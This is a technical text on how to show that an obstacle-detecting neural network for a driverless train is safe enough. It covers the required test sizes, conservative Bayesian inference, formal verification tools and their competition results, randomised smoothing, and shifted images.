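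ImageNet-Hard consists of images that networks tend to get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 of them to the ImageNet validation set. For 39% of these, human raters had accepted none of the proposed categories, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Many of the "hard" images were hard because the expected answer was wrong. Testers who look for ways to make a network fail should therefore check the label after each failure. But if they check only the failures, every correction lowers the miss rate, and wrong labels that make a miss look like a success remain uncorrected. They also need to recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

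### Why full coverage fails

If engineers describe every scene on the line by ten conditions, such as light, rain, season, and the type and distance of the obstacle, with three possible values for each, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. A test with 30,000 encounters leaves at least 29,049 combinations untested. One success in a combination is also weak evidence, since a network that misses 90% of the obstacles there would still succeed one time in ten. Showing a miss rate below $10^{-4}$ separately in every combination would take about 1.8 billion encounters.

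These conditions summarise the images only crudely. Forsberg and colleagues consider a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with $2^{24}$ possible colours. The number of possible pictures has nearly 1.9 million digits. Almost all of these pictures look like random noise, but nobody can list the ones that a camera might produce.

Testers can cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Ten conditions with three values each have 405 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. This is a good way to find faults that appear only when two conditions occur together, such as low sun and wet rails. It can overlook faults that need three conditions, and because the scenes are chosen for variety, the results don't provide a miss rate.

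### How many encounters a test needs

If the miss probability $p$ is the same for every encounter and the outcomes are independent, the probability of $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The usual requirement is that a network exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p = 10^{-4}$, the test needs 29,956 encounters. Engineers call the result "95% confidence", meaning that a network with a miss rate of $10^{-4}$ or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a network that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

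If the test plan allows one miss, the condition becomes

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05,$$

and the test needs about 47,400 encounters. The testers have to choose the rule beforehand. If they plan for 30,000 encounters, see one miss, and only then extend the test to 47,400, a network at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing by one route or the other.

The table applies both rules to the limits worked out earlier for the chemical train. The last column shows how long the fleet of 100 trains would take to meet enough obstacles in ordinary service.

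| Situation | Limit on $p$ | Encounters, no miss | Encounters, one miss | Fleet time, no miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar that fails in 1% of the classifier's misses | $10^{-2}$ | 300 | 470 | 7 months |
| Radar that fails in half of them | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15,000 | 23,700 | 30 years |
| No radar | $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 47,400 | 60 years |
| No radar, suburban line | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 60 years |

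At $10^{-3}$ encounters per hour, 30,000 encounters take 30 million hours. The suburban line requires ten times as many encounters but has them ten times as often, so it takes the same number of hours. Without a second safeguard, the time required is about three divided by the tolerable collision rate, however often encounters occur.

A network can also meet its limit and still fail the test. If its true miss rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, a network therefore needs a true miss rate far below the limit.

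The railway can stage encounters by putting dummies, branches and old lorries on the track instead of waiting for people to stray onto it. At 100 encounters a day, the test would take ten months. But the formula would then give the miss rate only for staged obstacles. If the staff use the same four dummies in daylight, 30,000 successful detections provide little evidence about whether the system would detect a child at dusk.

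In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot confirm the extremely low failure rates required of the most critical software. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than $10^{-9}$ times per hour would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. A change to the code invalidates the record. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers takes far more miles if deaths occur during the driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*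 (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 4.97 billion miles for that case, with about 43 deaths expected even if the cars met the target.

### Why frames are not separate tests

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 600 images of an obstacle in a 20-second encounter, so 30,000 test images may come from only 50 encounters. Fifty encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is below about 6%, which is nearly 600 times the limit.

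Treating frames as independent can also make a mediocre network look excellent. Suppose the network misses a person on the track in 10% of frames, and the train fails to brake only if the network misses the person in four frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of this is $0.1^4 = 10^{-4}$, which is exactly the limit. But if the network never detects one person in ten and always detects the others, its error rate per frame is still 10%, and the train fails to brake in 10% of encounters.

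Reality probably lies in between. Suppose nine encounters in ten are easy, with a miss in 5% of frames, and one in ten is hard, with a miss in 55% of frames. The average is still 10%. Even if the frames within each encounter are independent, the chance of four misses in a row is

$$0.9 \times 0.05^4 + 0.1 \times 0.55^4 \approx 0.009,$$

about 90 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the hard encounters. The frame error rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart. Whole encounters can depend on one another too. Fifty people at the same crossing on the same foggy morning are a much weaker test than fifty people at different places and times of year.

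### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation includes what engineers knew about the network before the test, which the formula $(1-p)^n$ leaves out. The assessor states how probable each value of $p$ is (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the test results. But nobody knows the complete prior. A convenient choice, such as treating all values as equally likely, adds assumptions that the assessor can't justify, and the result may be dangerously optimistic.

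Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior. For example, the assessor might state only that $p$ is at most some small value $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a version for self-driving cars, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) builds a safety argument for neural networks around the method.

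For a test without misses, the worst case is easy to find. It places probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the limit $p_0$, where a network is too dangerous but most likely to escape detection. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the probability that the network meets the limit is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

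For the chemical train, $p_0 = 10^{-4}$. If the assessor is 90% sure that $p$ is at most $10^{-5}$, about 8,300 encounters raise the probability to 95%. If the assessor is only 50% sure of this, it takes about 32,700, which is more than the ordinary test requires. If the assessor is 90% sure only that $p$ is at most $10^{-4}$, the probability stays at 90% however many tests are run, because the worst case then consists of networks just inside and just outside the limit, which no test can tell apart.

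The saving depends almost entirely on the prior, which is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues want to derive it from how developers built the network. They split the network's error into three parts: the error that even a perfect classifier would make because the correct label is uncertain, the error due to the chosen type of network, and the error due to imperfect training. In their view, good development should aim to reduce the last two to zero, and evidence of good development can justify some prior confidence. But there is no agreed rule for converting a training log and a set of proofs into "90% sure that $p$ is at most $10^{-5}$". On a railway, the first part alone could exceed $10^{-5}$ if a hedge sometimes hides people until it is too late to brake.

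The method also assumes independent tests, a frozen network and a constant operational profile. Retraining the network therefore means starting a new test record, and a new timetable that brings more trains at dusk may do so too. Zhao and colleagues think dependence between tests matters little when failures are rare, but they call for more study. They also treat each camera image as a test, which would bring back the problem of frames for the train. The method does not make road testing practical either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares it with RAND's approach and with ordinary Bayesian priors, and the required mileage is prohibitively high in every example.

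### Weighting local errors by the operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to extract more information from each labelled image. They divide the space of possible images into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i \, \lambda_i,$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next image in service falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies an image from that cell. The result, $\lambda$, is the probability that it misclassifies the next image. This is the earlier calculation for day and night with far more groups, each of them tiny.

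To find $\lambda_i$, Dong and colleagues make many small random changes to an image and count how often the network misclassifies the result. Where a mathematical proof covers part of a cell, they can also use the proof. They estimate $Op_i$ from the density of collected images around the cell. They keep each cell smaller than the distances they observe between images with different labels, so that everything inside it should have the same correct label.

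The estimates depend on several assumptions that can fail. The collected images must follow the operational profile, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect balanced data instead. All images within a cell must be equally likely, but real changes in light or weather don't resemble random changes to pixels. The estimates for different cells must also be independent.

Dong and colleagues' weakest assumption is that the network is better than guesswork in every cell. They rely on it for cells that contain no labelled image, where they take the network's majority prediction as the correct label. If the network consistently classifies mattresses as clear track, a cell of mattress images counts as free of errors.

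In one artificial problem, the network classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The method estimates an error rate of 0.49%, but the network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. In another problem, the estimate is 0.83% and the test error is 8%. If the test points follow the operational profile, both figures should measure the same error rate, and a safety case couldn't use the lower one without explaining the difference. Part of the explanation may be that the network itself labelled the empty cells.

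The space of possible photographs has far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a smaller set of features and evaluate a sample of cells built around the collected images. The sample has no cell for a kind of obstacle that nobody has photographed. Developers can still use the method to find which common kinds of image are fragile, but its $\lambda$ is a rate per image and doesn't replace the count of encounters.

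### The Bremen estimate for a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assess obstacle detection for a driverless freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h. The tolerable rate of missed obstacles is $10^{-7}$ per hour. They assume that an image classifier misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggested that no classifier then available would get below 2%. They also assume the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day.

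They reach the target by combining six classifiers in three modules. Each module contains a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and reports an obstacle if either finds one. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. If all six classifiers fail independently, a module misses $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ of obstacles, and the rate for the whole system is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour},$$

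about 300 times better than required. By the same formula a single module would miss $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ obstacles per hour (the paper prints $6 \times 10^{-5}$), which is far too many.

The argument depends on the six classifiers making errors independently. If one obstacle in 1,000 is invisible to all six, perhaps a grey sheet of metal on grey ballast, the rate of shared misses is at least $8 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, more than 800 times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, such obstacles must make up fewer than about one in 830,000. Testing this directly would require 2.5 million encounters with obstacles without a shared miss, so the design replaces one very demanding statistical claim with another.

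Gleirscher and colleagues propose an indirect test instead. For each image, software identifies the pixels that were essential to each classifier's result, and a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are unrelated, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' misses are independent. This doesn't follow, because two classifiers can rely on different parts of a person and both fail when the whole person is in shadow. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect fog or snow and stop the train, but that doesn't cover obstacles that are hard to see in otherwise clear images.

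They also propose a way to look for kinds of obstacle that a network can't see. A mathematical analysis of the network sorts the images that it reports as obstacles into classes, and testers draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they own the full set of cards. If class $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws is

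$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_i \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\, dx.$$

The testers then imagine one more class, which appears with probability $p_u$ and which the network always misses. They keep testing until that class would almost certainly have appeared. If it hasn't appeared, they conclude that it probably doesn't exist.

Gleirscher and colleagues present this method as an alternative to counting misses, which needs too many samples when misses are rare. But this method also needs many samples when the imagined class is rare, because the chance that the class fails to appear in $n$ draws is $(1-p_u)^n$, the same expression as before. For a class that makes up one obstacle in 10,000, 95% confidence still takes about 30,000 independent draws, and the testers need a collection of images that contains such obstacles in the right proportion. The method does cover the network's internal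 behaviour better. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops it further and describes this coverage as essential to show that the tests have exercised the whole trained network.

### Simulated encounters

A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight. It can show a child in front of a train without endangering anyone, and its labels are exact because the program sets the position of every object. Forsberg and colleagues consider synthetic images necessary in aviation, where flight tests are expensive and some situations are too dangerous to stage.

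A network may behave differently on simulated and real images. Forsberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained only on synthetic images did worse on real ones than networks trained on real images. Networks trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones did best. The experiment shows that networks are sensitive to the difference, but because it concerns training, it doesn't measure how well a simulated test predicts a real miss rate. Forsberg and colleagues also found that most simulators of the time imitated ordinary cameras, and that developers still needed physically correct images of several kinds of weather for other sensors, such as infrared cameras.

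Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real encounters in it and comparing the results. The dangerous disagreement is an obstacle that the network detects in the simulator but misses on the track. If $d$ is the probability of such a disagreement, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{simulated}} + d.$$

If the safety case relies on this inequality alone, engineers can show that $p_{\text{real}}$ is at most $10^{-4}$ only by showing that $d$ is also below $10^{-4}$. That takes at least 30,000 matched pairs without a dangerous disagreement. Each pair includes a real encounter, so the railway still needs that many real encounters even with a simulator. The simulator can help engineers decide which ones to stage. For example, if the network repeatedly misses simulated people lying between the rails at dusk, staff can put a dummy there the same evening.

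## Mathematical proofs about a network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, which can contain far more images than anyone could test. For image classifiers, the set is usually a single photograph and every image that differs from it only slightly. Testing cannot give this guarantee, because even after running a network on 30,000 encounters, testers may not know what it will do with the next image.

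### Local robustness

Let $f(x)$ be the category that a network assigns to image $x$. The network is locally robust at $x$, for a distance $\epsilon$, if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

Most proofs measure the distance between two images by the largest change to any single number in the image, written $\ell_\infty$. With $\epsilon = 2/255$, every colour value can move up or down by up to two brightness levels, independently of the others. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its neighbourhood contains $5^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The other common measure, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change to a few pixels or a slight change to many.

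*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines a single classification decision as safe if the network gives the same label to every image in a neighbourhood of the original. Because there is no specification in the usual sense to check the network against, the paper assumes that a person would give all of those images the same label.

A network that gives every image the same label would also pass a test of robustness alone, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which they can prove robustness.

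### Three ways to bound a score

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and reports an obstacle when its score is positive. It has two hidden units. Each applies the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, a very common step in image networks:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \quad \text{score} = h_2 - h_1.$$

The original image is (0.5, 0.5) and each input may change by up to 0.1, so both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The proof must show that the score stays positive throughout this range.

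**Interval bounds** track the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the network. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. By the same reasoning, $h_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which proves the property, although the true minimum is 0.3.

If the inputs can range over [0.3, 0.7], the same calculation gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and the proof fails. The property still holds, because the true minimum is 0.1. The calculation combines the lowest $h_2$, which needs both inputs at 0.3, with the highest $h_1$, which needs $x_1$ at 0.7, and no single input can produce both.

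**Linear relaxation** keeps some of the connection between the units by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. When $z$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $0.5z + 0.2$, so $h_1 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2$. The input to $h_2$ is always positive here, so $h_2$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{score} \ge 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.7,$$

which is −0.1 at worst. That is closer to the truth but still proves nothing.

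**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and the score is $2x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, which is also at least 0.1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

| Range of each input | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound (true minimum) |
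|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| [0.3, 0.7] | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

All three methods are sound, meaning that any property they prove is true. Only branch and bound is also complete, meaning that with enough time it can prove or disprove any property it is given. This can take very long because each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check. Fifty such ReLUs could produce about $10^{15}$ cases.

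### What the tools can handle

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that searches for an input that meets the given conditions but produces a forbidden output. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property. The solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it allows the input and output values of a ReLU to be temporarily inconsistent, corrects them as it proceeds, and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary.

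Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test problem that shows why it is so hard. Each logical formula in the test becomes a small ReLU network with one input for each true-or-false variable. The network can produce a certain output exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A tool that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks would therefore also quickly settle every such formula, which computer scientists have been trying to do for decades.

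This result concerns the worst case, and tools have become much faster on many practical cases. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case.

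The competition's main track had 13 tools and 3,373 cases, on networks ranging from about a hundred weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A much simpler entry, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without branching, produced only 544 proofs.

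The 94% figure is a poor guide to image networks because nearly a third of the cases concern a tiny network that classifies sentences. On the ten benchmarks that involve classifying images or detecting objects in them, α,β-CROWN settled 941 of 1,147 cases (82%) and proved the property in 682. The table gives its results on six of the ten.

| Images and network | Weights | Time limit per case | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples |
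|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks trained for provability | not given | 6 min on average | 60 | 27 | 11 |

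A network's size evidently doesn't determine how hard the proof is. VGG-16 is the largest network, and some of its cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the tool ran out of time on 77 of their 200 cases. People who propose benchmarks remove cases that are too easy, so these shares don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary test images.

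The traffic-sign networks matter most for a safety case. They classify up to 96% of German signs correctly, and the permitted changes to an image range from 1 to 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of the cases. The input closest in size to a real camera image, with 1.2 million numbers, comes from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its cases, which were in a secondary track.

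Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but it then classifies less accurately. Ladner and colleagues report six such networks, each checked on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 levels, the best certified accuracy was 66%, from a network whose ordinary accuracy was 84%. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 35% and 57%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. A railway that chose the provable network would accept many more errors on unaltered images to get guarantees about altered ones.

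### Wrong answers from the tools

Verification tools have bugs. The organisers of the competition penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong answer. Agate had 955 wrong answers, mostly or entirely because of a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. The organisers' count doesn't separate invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which could lead engineers to deploy a dangerous network. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, on a benchmark that its own developers had proposed and that contained deliberately hidden counterexamples.

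The count can also miss false proofs. For most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. That benchmark leaves out nearly all the images with known counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. On another benchmark, where other tools found eight counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties. The competition can't establish whether ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs are correct.

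Some results that count as "verified" aren't proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds if its estimated range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but it still scored full marks on two benchmarks. Two other tools can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A safety case that cites a proof should therefore name the tool, its version and the method.

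A better safeguard is for the tool to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 cases and no penalties, and its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A written proof would be particularly useful for a tool like this, because a reviewer who doesn't trust the code could check the proof instead.

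### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up on analysing the network's internal calculations and changes the way it is used. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier $g$ from the original network $f$ as

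$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The label of $g$ then stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

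where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the observed probability $p_A$ of the top label. This network has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the change. Moving the image a distance $d$ towards that boundary reduces the probability of the top label to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it works for a network of any size.

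Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculate a lower confidence bound for $p_A$. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $g$ is not robust. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$.

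On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. These radii are small. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so darkening every value by a single level out of 255 is a change of size

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.5.$$

People would hardly notice such a change, yet it lies outside the radius of 1.0.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, so a train would have to run $g$ in service. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on the hardware of the time, and the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%, but each prediction takes about a hundred times as much computation.

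Papers disagree on whether such a guarantee is good enough for safety. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) concludes that smoothing allows models to be used confidently in safety-critical systems. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, because even an error rate below 0.1% leaves some false certificates and a lower rate needs many more noisy copies. It argues instead for networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change. If the top score leads the runner-up by $m$, and that lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no change smaller than $m/L$ alters the label.

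The objection that a certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong seems weak for a safety case. When every copy gets the same label, cutting that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The miss rate already rests on a test with 95% confidence, so a certificate with 99.9% confidence is not the weakest part of the argument. The small radius and the computing time are more serious limitations.

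Smoothing normally requires a network trained on noisy images, but more recent work makes the method easier to apply to existing networks. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how developers can keep a classifier they have already trained by adding a denoiser, a second network that cleans each noisy copy before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, achieve the best results as denoisers. The denoiser becomes part of the perception component, so the safety case has to cover it too.

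### What a proof adds to a safety case

For the chemical train, a verification tool might prove that the network will report the obstacle in each of 1,000 listed photographs, as long as no pixel value changes by more than two levels. Testing can't establish this because there are too many combinations of changes to try. Given such a proof, an attacker who can alter the images only within that limit can't make the network miss any of those 1,000 obstacles.

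But the next obstacle won't be on the list. Changing a person's coat from dark to pale, or moving the person one step to the left, changes hundreds of pixels by perhaps 100 levels each. The 1,000 neighbourhoods are tiny, separate regions, and a tool can't check the images between them without a specification of "pedestrian". ACAS Xu avoids this problem because each of its five inputs describes the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state a property for a whole range of situations.

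The railway still has to sample encounters to reach a conclusion about new ones. Suppose it gathered 30,000 representative encounters and proved for each one that the network reports the obstacle in time despite any change of up to two levels. By the calculation in the previous section, it could then be 95% confident that the probability of a new encounter lacking this property is at most $10^{-4}$. This is a stronger result than an ordinary test provides, but it needs just as many encounters, and the bound would not hold if even one proof failed. Current certified accuracies are far too low to expect every proof to succeed. Developers can also use local proofs to estimate reliability, as Dong and colleagues do, but this approach has the weaknesses described earlier.

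The permitted changes differ from most of those that affect camera images in practice. Even ordinary sensor noise may take an image outside the proved neighbourhood without visibly changing it. If the noise has a standard deviation of one level, tens of thousands of the six million values in a two-megapixel image will differ from their true value by more than two levels. A light fog that blends each pixel with 10% of a pale grey at level 200 raises a black pixel by 20 levels. A signal post that hides half a person replaces all the pixels that would have shown that half. The next section covers how much such changes affect real networks.

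The arithmetic may also differ. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In common 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. The competition's organisers tightened their rules for 2026 because of rounding. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that violated it only within the permitted tolerance. The organisers now evaluate every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere.

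A train's onboard computer might use a different processor, or 8-bit whole numbers to save power. Engineers can allow for this by proving a margin. If they prove that the score in the small example is at least 0.1 and that rounding changes it by at most 0.01, the deployed score stays positive. Otherwise, they have to verify the network in the train's arithmetic. PyRAT, one of the competition's tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. This objection to proofs is therefore mainly a matter of engineering effort, unlike the lack of a specification for "pedestrian".

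### Proofs over weather, lighting and camera position

Verification researchers have a good reply to the complaint about fog. Instead of letting every pixel vary independently, they can put a small calculation in front of the network that produces the altered images. For a simple fog of density $t$ and brightness $A$, it would be

$$x'(t) = (1 - t)\,x + t\,A.$$

The tool then has to prove that the network reports the obstacle for every $t$ from 0 to, say, 0.3. Individual pixels may change a lot, but $t$ is the only unknown, and the tool can divide its range into short intervals. The same method works for a change in lighting that multiplies every pixel by one factor. Rotation is harder because each new pixel mixes several old ones in proportions that vary with the angle, so the tool has to bound the resulting pixel values over small ranges of angle.

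The competition includes such a test for camera position, called MetaRoom. It uses a dense three-dimensional model of indoor scenes to calculate how each image changes as the camera moves forwards or turns. The best tools settled 99 of 100 cases, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. However, Ladner and colleagues give example ranges of only 0.01 millimetres and $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ degrees in either direction. If each proof covers 0.02 millimetres, covering one metre of a train's approach would take 50,000 proofs for a single scene and a single line of movement.

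Part of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark simplifies the problem. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, then lets each pixel vary independently within that range. Most of the resulting images could not come from any camera position, so a counterexample may be an impossible image, and the proofs cover far more images than the movement can produce.

Other benchmarks use a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers. One generator slants handwritten digits in realistic ways. Six tools settled all 72 of its cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Another generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network has to estimate that distance from the picture. The best tools settled 20 of 21 cases, but only 8 were proofs. In the other 12,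 they found inputs for which the estimated distance fell outside the permitted range.

A benchmark about an aircraft on a taxiway comes closest to a safety requirement. A generator network draws the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the environment, and a second network uses that image to steer. Tools can therefore verify a statement about positions and steering rather than pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The property is still fairly technical because it requires the output to stay close to a simpler linear model of the controller, which engineers can use to analyse the aircraft's path.

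All these proofs depend on how well the generator or the three-dimensional model represents real scenes. Even after a proof over every image the generator can produce, the railway would still need about 30,000 real encounters to check this, as it would with a simulator. If none of the generator's training photographs showed a mattress on the track, the generator will probably never produce an image of one, and the proof won't cover that case.

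## Experiments with shifted, degraded and manipulated images

Engineers can also test how accurately a network classifies images in fog. They run the network on photographs taken in fog, or on clear ones to which software has added fog, and compare the results with those for clear images. Such tests work for networks of any size and can cover changes that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as using the network at another hospital, but they prove nothing about images outside the experiment.

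### Five ways in which images can shift

After fresh snow, a person on the chemical train's track is still an obstacle but looks different in the camera's images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same.

A change in class frequencies can do harm even if every image resembles the training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If a classifier flagged 95% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of the others at both places, about 83% of its alarms would be correct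 at Mount Sinai but only about 10% at the NIH, where doctors might soon start to ignore them.

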